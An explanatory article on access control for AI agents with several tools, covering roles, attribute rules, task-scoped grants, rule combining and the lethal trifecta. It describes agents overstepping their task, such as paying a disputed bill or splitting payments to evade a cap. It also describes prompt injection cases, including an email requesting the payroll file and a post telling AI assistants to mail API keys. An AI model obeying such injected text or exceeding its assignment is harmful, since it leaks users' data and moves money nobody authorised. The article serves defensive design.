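# Permission design for AI agents that use several tools: roles, combined grants, separation of duties and conditional approval

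## What a permission for an agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and making tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is one request to an outside function, with its arguments, such as a request to read a particular file or send a message to a particular address. Somebody has to decide which tools an agent may use, on which resources, in which combinations, and when it must stop and ask for approval. Computer security researchers worked on the same problem in the 1960s, when many users began to share one machine, and most of the field's vocabulary still fits. The field's working assumption that a program does what its author wrote, so anyone who has read it knows what access it will request, fits agents poorly because an agent makes its plan as it goes, from the text in its context.

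Suppose an AI office assistant works for the office manager of a small firm and has seven tools: read inbox, fetch web page, read payroll file, send email, add supplier, prepare payment and release payment. Adding a supplier puts it on the list of firms the company pays. Preparing a payment fills in the order, and releasing it moves the money. The last four tools are sinks, meaning calls through which data leaves or state changes. Fetching a web page can also be a sink, because the address the agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this as a common line of attack.

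### The path of a tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that began at Anthropic and, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. The protocol sets the format in which servers describe tools and clients call them. A server is the program that offers the tools, and a client is the program that runs beside the model.

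Suppose the manager types: tell Harlow Print that we will pay their invoice on Friday. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the specification on tool calls, gives the order of messages. With a guard in place, the path runs like this:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server answers with names, descriptions and the form of the arguments that each tool accepts, and the client puts the list in front of the model.
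2. The model reads the list and the manager's request, then writes out the name of a tool, send email, with an address and a message as arguments. So far nothing has happened except that a model has produced text.
3. The client picks up that text and a guard examines it. A guard is software outside the model that allows, refuses or holds a tool call before it runs.
4. If the guard allows the call, the client passes it to the server together with a credential.
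5. The server checks the credential and the arguments against its own rules, then hands the message to the mail system.
6. The result goes back to the client, which adds it to the text in front of the model, and the model picks its next call or stops.

The check happens twice, at steps 3 and 5, and the two checkers have different information. The host (the application around the client) has the whole conversation and can ask the user questions. The Model Context Protocol documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. The server receives a credential and a set of arguments, from which it can establish that the caller may send mail from this account, but not the reason for sending it.

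The model does not check permissions itself. Developers train models to resist suspicious instructions, and the Frontier Model Forum counts that as one layer of defence. The Forum also wants limits outside the model's reasoning, because text that the model reads cannot remove them.

How much of this checking takes place depends on who built the system. The specification requires servers to implement access controls, but only recommends that a human be able to deny a call. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles by itself, so this work falls to implementers. There are many of them. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

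Refusals return along the same path, as text. The specification recommends that clients show execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with other arguments. This is the right way to handle a badly formed date. If a server reports a refused payment the same way, the model is left with an unfinished task and the information that one way of completing it is blocked.

### Grants, principals and the access matrix

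A grant is one permission that an agent holds. It consists of an operation, the resources it covers and any conditions. A principal is a person, an agent or a reviewing model that holds grants and to which others attribute actions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) called the principal "the unit of accountability". If the office assistant logs in with the manager's account, the two are one principal, and nobody can tell from the payment log which of them released each payment.

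The access matrix is the standard picture of who may do what. Lampson set it out in general form in *Protection* (1971). Each row stands for a party that can act (Lampson's word was "domain"), each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists the operations that party may perform on that object. A small matrix for the office would look like this.

| | Inbox | Web | Payroll file | Outgoing mail | Supplier list | Payments |
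|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | read | fetch | read | send | add | prepare, release |
| Office assistant | read | fetch | read | send | add | prepare, release |
| Outside sender | deliver | | | | | |

Checking a permission means looking up a cell in the matrix. In Lampson's example, when domain *d* tries to read file *n*, the program that handles files examines the cell *A*(*d*, *n*) and refuses unless it contains "read". The guard does the same with the row "office assistant" and the column "payroll file", finds "read", and allows the call. Since most cells in a real matrix are empty, systems rarely store the whole matrix. They store either the rows, as lists of tickets called capabilities that each principal carries, or the columns, as access control lists attached to each object that name who may use it.

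A permission that names only an action is too coarse for an agent. "Send" covers both a polite reply to Harlow Print and an email with the whole payroll attached, which differ only in their arguments. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder imagined similar cases, such as a file that users could open only on weekdays between nine and four, and a salary file that showed only the entries under $15,000. A usable grant for the assistant might therefore let it prepare payments of up to 5,000 euros each to firms on the supplier list.

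A principal's authority is the set of outcomes it can bring about by any route its grants leave open. Even a careful matrix does not show this directly. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether someone named O'Hara could get at file X in any way. Answering requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether he may change the list of those who have access, then whether he may change the list of those who may change that list, and so on. The assistant's payment grant above covers only firms on the supplier list, but the assistant can also add suppliers, so its authority extends to paying anyone.

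### Least privilege, and the gap it leaves

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also held that a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else by default. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through that perhaps nobody notices. The argument is stronger for agents, because under the Model Context Protocol a server may change its set of tools over time. If the guard works from a list of forbidden tools, the assistant can use every new tool as soon as it appears.

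The word "job" is hard to apply to the assistant. A program that prints payslips has one job, which its author knew in advance, whereas the assistant is given its job each morning in a sentence or two of English. Over a month it may need all seven tools, but the message to Harlow Print needs only one. One solution is a role, a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns as a unit, which gives the assistant whatever its kind of work usually requires. The Frontier Model Forum raises a finer-grained alternative, in which the system grants permissions only when a task requires them and revokes them straight afterwards. It lists this as an open research question, partly because much of the value of agents lies in recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, where constant granting and revoking is disruptive.

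So an agent will normally be permitted to do more than it was asked to do. Its permissions cover every action the system will not stop, and its assignment is the part of those actions that someone asked it to perform. If the assistant opens the payroll file while writing to Harlow Print, it acts within its permissions but outside its assignment, and the guard does not block it.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate these limits when they define agency control as the aim that a model should not exceed user intent, tool privileges, or organizational policy. Tool privileges are the easiest of the three to check because they are written in a form that software can test. User intent mostly exists as a sentence that the model has to interpret. Firms have always tolerated the same gap between what human staff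 can access and what they are meant to do. A clerk may hold the key to the payroll cabinet but have no reason to open it most days, and firms could count on the clerk to know that and to want to keep the job.

### Complete mediation, and the question it does not ask

The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. They also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

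Parts of the current Model Context Protocol follow the first of these closely. Its servers keep no session, so a tool that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. Under the guidance for authenticated servers, this identifier "is a name, not a capability". Including it does not prove that the caller is authorized, so the server should check the caller's authorization against it each time. Mediation fails if there is a second route to the same system. If the assistant also had a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, and the shell could reach the mail system directly, the guard on send email would protect very little.

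In Lampson's idealized system, identification is foolproof. Programs share nothing and communicate only by messages, and the system stamps each message with the sender's number, which the sender cannot alter. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. A server that checks credentials properly has something close to this guarantee when it receives a call from the office assistant, but it still can't be sure whose idea the call was, which is often what matters for an agent.

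### The confused deputy

In security, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record statistics about its use there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

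The compiler's code was correct when it was written, as Hardy points out, and became wrong when the operators added the licence. The compiler then had rights from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually took fourteen *ands* and *ors* to write down.

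Hardy's remedy was the capability, here a token that both identifies the output file and authorizes writing to it. The user passes this token to the compiler. A user with no rights over the billing file has no token for it, so the attack fails even if nobody anticipated it.

An agent that reads strangers' text is the same kind of deputy. In the matrix, the outside sender's only permission is to deliver mail to the inbox. Suppose he sends an ordinary query about an invoice and adds below it that the assistant should send him the payroll file so that he can verify some bank details. The assistant reads the message, opens the file and sends it. Every check passes because the caller is the assistant, which has permission both to read the file and to send mail.

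This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads a piece of text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this kind indirect, to distinguish it from instructions an attacker types directly into the system. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to what they call instruction boundary collapse, a failure to keep commands separate from content. Tymshare's compiler received the user's input in a slot marked "file name", whereas the assistant receives the manager's request and the stranger's email as one run of text.

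That also weakens Hardy's remedy. In principle, the guard could protect the payroll by allowing a stranger's requests to run only with the stranger's rights. But the compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A model's call can depend on everything in its context, and no line of code shows whose words produced it. Capabilities can still limit what the assistant can reach, but to apply them in Hardy's way, the surrounding software would first have to track where each piece of text came from.

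### Three causes of one bad call

The assistant could release a payment of 48,000 euros that nobody wanted for several reasons. It might make a mistake, such as misreading the decimal point in an invoice for 4,800 euros. It might follow an instruction injected into the invoice. Or it might pursue its goal beyond its task. For example, if the manager asked it to sort out a supplier's complaint, it might pay the disputed bill to end the complaint. The Frontier Model Forum deals mainly with the first two causes, but it also warns of something close to the third, agents that fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend.

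The guard may receive the same call whether the agent has made a mistake, is being manipulated by an attacker, or is overstepping to finish its task. Permissions have to work in all three cases, but some are harder for a rule to handle than others. A limit of 5,000 euros per payment stops a payment that exceeds it because of a misplaced decimal point. But an attacker who has learned the limit can ask for 4,900, and a model still trying to settle a complaint can split a larger payment into ten instalments.

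## Roles and the tools they carry

In the small office's access matrix, the assistant's row is a copy of the manager's. An administrator could narrow it cell by cell, but would have to repeat the work for every new agent and tool. With role-based access control (RBAC), the administrator instead attaches permissions to roles, such as bookkeeper, and then assigns those roles to people or programs. The idea dates from the multi-user systems of the 1970s, but vendors and researchers used the term loosely until *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defined it precisely. The American standard ANSI/INCITS 359, from 2004, similarly defines a core model, a version with hierarchies, and a version with constraints, such as a ban on one person holding two conflicting roles.

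### The formal model

The core model has four sets: users *U*, roles *R*, permissions *P* and sessions *S*. A user is normally a human being, although Sandhu and colleagues noted in 1996 that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Two relations connect the sets:

- *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, the permission assignment, contains the pair (*p*, *r*) when role *r* carries permission *p*.
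- *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, the user assignment, contains the pair (*u*, *r*) when user *u* holds role *r*.

A role can have many permissions and many holders, and a user can hold many roles. A session is a stretch of work by one user with some of that user's roles switched on. The user of a session *s* never changes. The set of active roles, roles(*s*), can change at any time, but it can only include roles that *UA* gives to that user. The permissions available in the session are:

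permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some *r* ∈ roles(*s*) }

A user's available permissions are the union of those carried by their active roles. Roles the user holds but has not activated add no permissions, so someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive for most of the day.

A hierarchy lets one role inherit from another. In a hospital, a physician has every permission of a health-care provider plus some more, and a primary-care physician has all of those plus others again. Formally, the hierarchy is a partial order on *R*, in which *r* ≥ *r′* means that *r* is senior to *r′* or the same role. A user can activate any role that they hold or that is junior to one they hold, and the formula becomes:

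permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r′*) ∈ *PA* for some *r* ∈ roles(*s*) and some *r′* ≤ *r* }

Roles save work because people move in and out of them much faster than a role's permissions change. Sandhu and colleagues cite this finding from a study of 28 organizations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Deciding who is a bookkeeper comes up often, but it takes less technical skill than deciding what a bookkeeper may do, which an administrator does rarely.

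### Two roles for the office assistant

The assistant's seven tools divide fairly naturally into two roles.

| Role | Tools |
|---|---|
| Correspondence | read inbox, fetch web page, send email |
| Bookkeeping | read payroll file, add supplier, prepare payment, release payment |

The manager could hold a senior role, office management, that inherits the permissions of both junior roles. The administrator gives the assistant the two junior roles and sets up the client so that only one is active in any session.

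When the manager asks for a message to Harlow Print, the session has roles(*s*) = {correspondence} and three tools. If the stranger's email asking for the payroll file turns up in this session, it may still fool the assistant, but the correspondence role does not carry the "read payroll file" tool, so the guard refuses the call. In a bookkeeping session, the assistant can read the payroll, but it has no tool for sending email and no inbox through which a stranger's text could reach it. If both roles are active, the assistant has all seven tools and the attack works again.

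This protection depends on who activates the roles. In the core model, the user alone chooses which roles to activate, which makes sense for a human bookkeeper. But if the assistant could switch its own roles, the stranger would only need to add a sentence telling it to do so. The manager, or software that the assistant cannot instruct, therefore has to choose.

It also depends on what the agent already has in its context. Suppose the assistant reads the payroll in a bookkeeping session, and the client then switches it to correspondence without clearing the conversation. The assistant still has the salaries in its context and can now send email. The formula does not cover this because it counts only permissions, not what the agent has already read. A change of role therefore requires a fresh context as well as different tools.

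Splitting the roles also makes it harder to move information between them. Harlow Print's invoice arrives by email, but the bookkeeping role cannot read the inbox. Either someone transfers the invoice to the bookkeeping role, or the administrator gives that role permission to read the inbox, which lets text from strangers into sessions that can move money.

### What a role presupposes

Sandhu and colleagues considered roles more stable than their holders because an organization's activities usually change slowly. But the assistant's job changes with each request from the manager. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), a study of agents that share infrastructure, describes how permissions come with roles, which are coarse and change slowly, whereas assignments are narrow and change hourly. For example, a service account in a software-release system may be able to cancel any job in the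 project, though the agent's ticket covers only one pipeline.

Roles also require someone to know in advance what the work involves. An administrator can list a bookkeeper's tools because bookkeeping is a familiar job. The tools an agent needs may become clear only during the task. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to do what a to-do email from Alice says. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can tell that the job involves summarizing the inbox and posting the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service.

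Finally, roles rely on the judgement of the people who hold them. The 1996 models leave out duties, so they describe what bookkeepers may do but not what they ought to do. Some evidence suggests that agents judge this poorly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

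Developers also use "role" for a line in the prompt, such as "you are a bookkeeping assistant". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a prompt may steer behaviour but sets no enforceable boundary. A model told to act as a research analyst can still write a valid order to buy shares.

Defining one role per task would fix this, but it would require too many roles. Seven tools allow 127 non-empty sets, any of which might be exactly what some task needs. If roles also specified arguments, paying Harlow Print 4,800 euros and paying it 5,200 euros would be two separate roles. Large systems already had hundreds or thousands of roles in 1996, and *LLMAC* (2026), which proposes having a language model make access decisions, lists "role explosion" among the drawbacks of RBAC. The main advantage of roles is that an administrator makes a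 decision once and many people use it for years, and this is lost when one agent uses a role for ten minutes.

### Attribute-based rules

Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to the properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The office might have a rule that a finance agent can prepare a payment on a weekday if the supplier has been on the list for at least thirty days. This rule covers every supplier and finance agent, including those added later, so it can replace many roles.

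The work then shifts to maintaining the attributes. The thirty-day rule is reliable only if the date in the supplier record is correct and the assistant can't edit it. *LLMAC* identifies the complexity of managing attributes and policies as the main drawback of the approach, especially in large and varied systems. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) divides this work between a language model, which proposes labels for tools and other components, and people, who verify them. Connecting an attribute-based system to an agent is comparatively easy. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the change at about ten lines of code for its own system, but somebody still has to decide on the rules.

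Roles can also be combined with attribute-like conditions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a network-operations role that covers three tools. For one tool, the role inherits an existing reader role's permissions, adds one operation, and accepts only data-centre names that begin with one of three prefixes. The model is never shown tools outside its list.

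### Progent: rules on the arguments of a call

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation* deliberately leaves arguments out of its rules, because an attacker may have manipulated them. Shi and colleagues built Progent on the opposite view, that a guard most needs to check the arguments. An attacker who controls the recipient's address gains nothing if the rule already limits the assistant to an address that came from a source the attacker could not reach.

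A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and says what happens after a refusal. Conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. In simplified notation, a policy for one of the manager's requests might be:

```
allow   send_email       when to == "Harlow Print"
allow   prepare_payment  when supplier == "Harlow Print" and amount <= 5000
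forbid  release_payment
```

For each call, the guard checks the rules that forbid use of that tool first, then the rules that allow it. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the model a message explaining the reason and suggesting it try something else. Shi and colleagues sent the message by default.

A language model usually writes the policy, but none takes part in this check. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical for people to write rules for every step of every possible task, so a model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*) and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true,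 checks which one applies for all possible arguments at once. Narrowings take effect immediately, and expansions need approval. In the to-do example, giving the agent the Slack tool is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that do banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Both the agent and the policy writer ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A cruder defence that removed entire tools before each AgentDojo task let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work.

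In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues meant this to represent the worst case, a user who approves everything. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the headline figures, because a fooled policy writer could have widened the policy unchecked. The 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies against the attacks in that benchmark. Even its first draft, with no later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

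*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the policy. The criticism seems to concern an earlier version of Progent that lacked the solver. The solver resolves the problem if someone refuses policy expansions or reviews them carefully, but not if they approve every one.

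Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. A forged invoice from Harlow Print for a sum below the limit would be one example.

### Grants that last for one task

A role remains in force until somebody revokes it, whereas task-based access control ties a grant to a task. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines a version in which one function maps a task to the tools it needs, and another maps the task and each tool to the operations it needs there. The grant is the resulting set of tool-operation pairs, and it expires when the task ends. The definition is simple because it leaves the hard part, determining what the task needs, to the two functions.

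People can specify the permissions each task needs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested task-scoped credentials with permissions that the researchers had specified in this way. Such a test can show whether a service enforces narrow grants correctly, but not whether anyone could produce them for a thousand requests a day. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to produce grants for subagents, which do parts of a job for a main agent. In one example about a disputed land boundary, the untrained model gave a survey analyst subagent access to a whole directory and three tools. The trained model gave it permission to read three files, and the task still succeeded. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration.

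Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, use the task to derive the exact arguments an agent may pass to a tool. OAuth is the standard that web services commonly use to let one program act for a user. It can grant permission to make transfers, but its ordinary scopes cannot limit that permission to a transfer of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* argues that finer scopes would not fix this, because amounts vary continuously, combinations of arguments multiply, and some values do not exist until the task is running.

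In PAuth, each server reads the user's task and works out a formula for the call it should receive. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase's server expects a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi's server signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed amounts, swapped tools or skipped the user's conditions.

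PAuth needs no policy from an administrator and no approval from the user for calls that fit the task. But every server must sign the values it returns and have access to a language model that can translate the task correctly. The user must also review each task carefully before sending it, and the design assumes unambiguous wording. PAuth therefore suits "transfer $100 to Bob" much better than "sort out Harlow Print's complaint", because a bank cannot calculate anything from the second request.

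Sharma and colleagues see this as an addition to standing limits. A cap of $500 per payment doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100, but the cap still helps if the user makes a mistake. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) likewise treats the role as an upper bound and sets a narrower task grant within it. A data-reading role would never include a tool for writing or sending, even if the agent's plan included one. Progent has a similar layer of fixed rules, written by hand, that its task-specific policies cannot override.

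### What Microsoft and NIST advise

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends designing agents' roles around discrete tasks rather than teams or organization charts. Its examples are read-only knowledge retrieval, summarizing labelled documents and creating a draft ticket. Microsoft also suggests separate roles for reading and writing, a list of approved tools, and extra approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data.

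Microsoft suggests giving each agent one stable identity, with a named human owner and a stated purpose, rather than a new identity for each task. The agent activates more powerful roles for a limited time. This is close to the 1996 idea of a session, with an expiry time added. The guidance describes a familiar failure in which a team gives an agent a broad reader role for a pilot, the work expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wide write access without rethinking the role. Microsoft also warns that individually reasonable roles can be dangerous in combination, and that prompts can't replace hard limits. This advice is sensible, but the guidance offers no measurements of how well such roles work in practice.

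NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, raises but does not answer the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It proposes a project on agents inside companies that would produce a practice guide, and it lists standards to try, including OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and an attribute-based system called Next Generation Access Control. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session for November.

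### Whether permissions can follow the task

Kanchi argues that no organization reissues its access policies for every ticket, and that least privilege at the level of tasks "is not achievable at scale". People have always used process and review to handle the difference between what permissions allow and what a task requires, so Kanchi concludes that an agent should keep to its assignment even when nothing would stop it from doing otherwise. Kanchi assumes this limit on permissions and does not test it. The claim describes quite well how organizations manage access for human staff, but software that can read a ticket might also be able to issue the permissions for it.

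In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that scoping access to each task was infeasible for people, but an agent's task arrives as text that a machine can read. Noyan trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions a task needs, using 500 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, and tested it on another 100. Noyan scored each method by how much exposure it removed compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, counting dangerous permissions up to three times as much as harmless ones.

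Fixed roles for each department removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the task model raised this to 84.4%. So most of the permissions in a department's role are unnecessary for any given task, at least in this company. However, the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task did need, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With roles and the task model together, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they required. At that rate, if the office manager gave the assistant fifty tasks a day, eleven or twelve would fail or come back with a request for more access.

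Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they needed and that average precision be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left only 11% of tasks short at its main setting but gave 42% of them a permission they did not need. Noyan also points out that if an attacker can influence the task description, the task model will grant whatever the altered description seems to call for. The role ceiling does not read the description, which is a good reason to keep it even though it added only 0.2 percentage points to the task model's result.

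Kanchi's claim about what is possible is therefore too strong, but the reply does not yet show a system that a firm could deploy. Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the permissions themselves. One permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, partly because it covers both harmless and highly sensitive records. A better model cannot fix this because it has no way to grant access to one kind of record without the other. The same problem arises between organizations, where *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely adopted vocabulary that would let a service check what task a person approved.

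## How separate grants combine

An agent usually holds several grants at once, which raises two questions even if an administrator has written each one carefully. The first is whether the guard allows a call when several grants or rules apply to it. Administrators settle this by choosing a rule for combining verdicts. The second is what the agent can bring about by making a series of permitted calls. The answer depends on what the tools do and what passes between them, not on a rule that anyone chooses.

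### Union and intersection

Roles combine by union, so activating another role can only widen what the office assistant may do. This is convenient because an administrator can write each role without looking at the others, but perhaps nobody has looked at the combination.

Delegation calls for intersection. Suppose the manager lets a junior clerk use the assistant. The clerk may read the inbox and send mail, but may not see the payroll. If the guard consults only the assistant's permissions, the clerk can ask the assistant for everyone's salary and get it. This is the confused deputy again, with a colleague in place of the stranger. The guard should therefore allow only what both the assistant and the person it is working for may do:

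permissions(agent acting for user) = permissions(agent) ∩ permissions(user)

Conditions intersect too. If the assistant may prepare payments of up to 5,000 euros and the clerk up to 1,000, the guard refuses a payment of 3,000. If the assistant hands part of the job to a subagent, the guard intersects three sets of permissions. However long the chain of delegation, the last agent never has a permission that any principal before it lacks.

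Intersecting permissions protects less against prompt injection. The guard intersects the assistant's permissions with those of whoever is logged in. The manager may use all seven tools, so during the manager's session the intersection removes nothing, and the stranger's request for the payroll still goes through.

### When two rules disagree

Roles in the core model only grant permissions, so they never contradict each other. Policy languages also let administrators write prohibitions, so one call can match both a rule that permits it and a rule that forbids it. XACML, a policy language that the standards body OASIS first ratified in 2003, requires the administrator to choose a combining algorithm for each policy. Under "deny overrides", one applicable denial is enough to refuse the call. Under "permit overrides", one applicable permission is enough to allow it. Under "first applicable",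 the guard checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

Suppose the assistant tries to prepare a payment of 4,800 euros to Harlow Print, a firm on the supplier list that changed its bank details last week. Two rules apply. Rule 1 permits finance agents to prepare payments of up to 5,000 euros to firms on the supplier list. Rule 2 denies payments to any supplier that changed its bank details in the past thirty days.

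| Combining algorithm | Verdict on the payment |
|---|---|
| Deny overrides | refuse |
| Permit overrides | allow |
| First applicable, rule 1 listed first | allow |
| First applicable, rule 2 listed first | refuse |

Fraudsters often announce new bank details before sending an invoice, so refusal is the better outcome here. Permit overrides suits exceptions, such as a rule that lets the firm's owner pay a supplier during a spending freeze. First applicable is easy to follow in a short list, but an administrator who adds a broad permission at the top switches off every prohibition below it. Progent's order of checks amounts to deny overrides with refusal as the default. That seems right when a language model writes some of the rules, because no permission it drafts can cancel a prohibition that a person wrote.

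XACML also offers "deny unless permit", which is less strict than its name suggests. It refuses only calls that no rule permits, so it allows the payment to Harlow Print because rule 1 permits it. The algorithms also differ when data is missing. If the supplier record has no date for the last change of bank details, the guard cannot evaluate rule 2, and XACML calls the result "indeterminate". Under deny overrides, the combined verdict is then also indeterminate and a cautiously configured guard refuses the payment, whereas deny unless permit still allows it.

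### From single calls to chains

Each of these algorithms checks one call at a time, so none can catch a harm that arises only from a sequence of calls. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing an executive summary with four tools that an administrator approved separately. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. Every call passes its check, and salary data meant for internal use goes out in the email, even though nobody has attacked the agent. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering and propose tracking data as it moves between tools.

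An attacker can also create such a chain on purpose. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant for the latest social media posts about a security conference. One post contains the conference's name and a request that any AI assistant reading it run a "routine diagnostic", which means reading a local configuration file and mailing its contents to an outside address. The file holds the user's API keys, which are passwords for other services. The attacker installs nothing on the victim's machine and needs to know little about its setup. The tool that fetches posts cannot read files, and the tool that reads files cannot send mail, but the model can use them in sequence. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes the same problem with servers. A weather server cannot query the user's bank, but it can return text that tells the assistant to do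 so.

Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public Model Context Protocol servers. They judged that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) could serve in such an attack by bringing in outside text, collecting private data or sending it away. These tools were on 370 of the servers (27.2%). The study covers only what servers publish, so it does not measure how many users have connected tools for all three steps.

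### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced this kind of attack to three properties. Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argued that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

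One product can supply all three. The official server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, let an agent read public issue reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. Willison points out that this doesn't protect users who combine tools themselves, since no vendor sees the combination.

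*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a hypothetical product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system, each for an ordinary daily task. Malicious text in any one of them can then cause the agent to leak data from all the others. Enabling fewer tools lowers this risk, but users without technical training may not realize it exists.

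### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October, turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three and cannot start a new session with an empty context, Meta says it should not work autonomously and asks for supervision, such as human approval. The form of the rule comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, Chromium's developers have told each other since 2019 to pick at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

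Meta's B and C are wider than their counterparts in the trifecta, which describes only data theft. B adds sensitive systems to private data, and C adds changes of state to communication. Meta's version therefore also covers an agent that wires money to a stranger or deletes a database.

The rule does not depend on judging whether the model would fall for an attack. Meta meant it to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, and there was good reason to doubt that they could at the time. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

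### Why the rule counts per session

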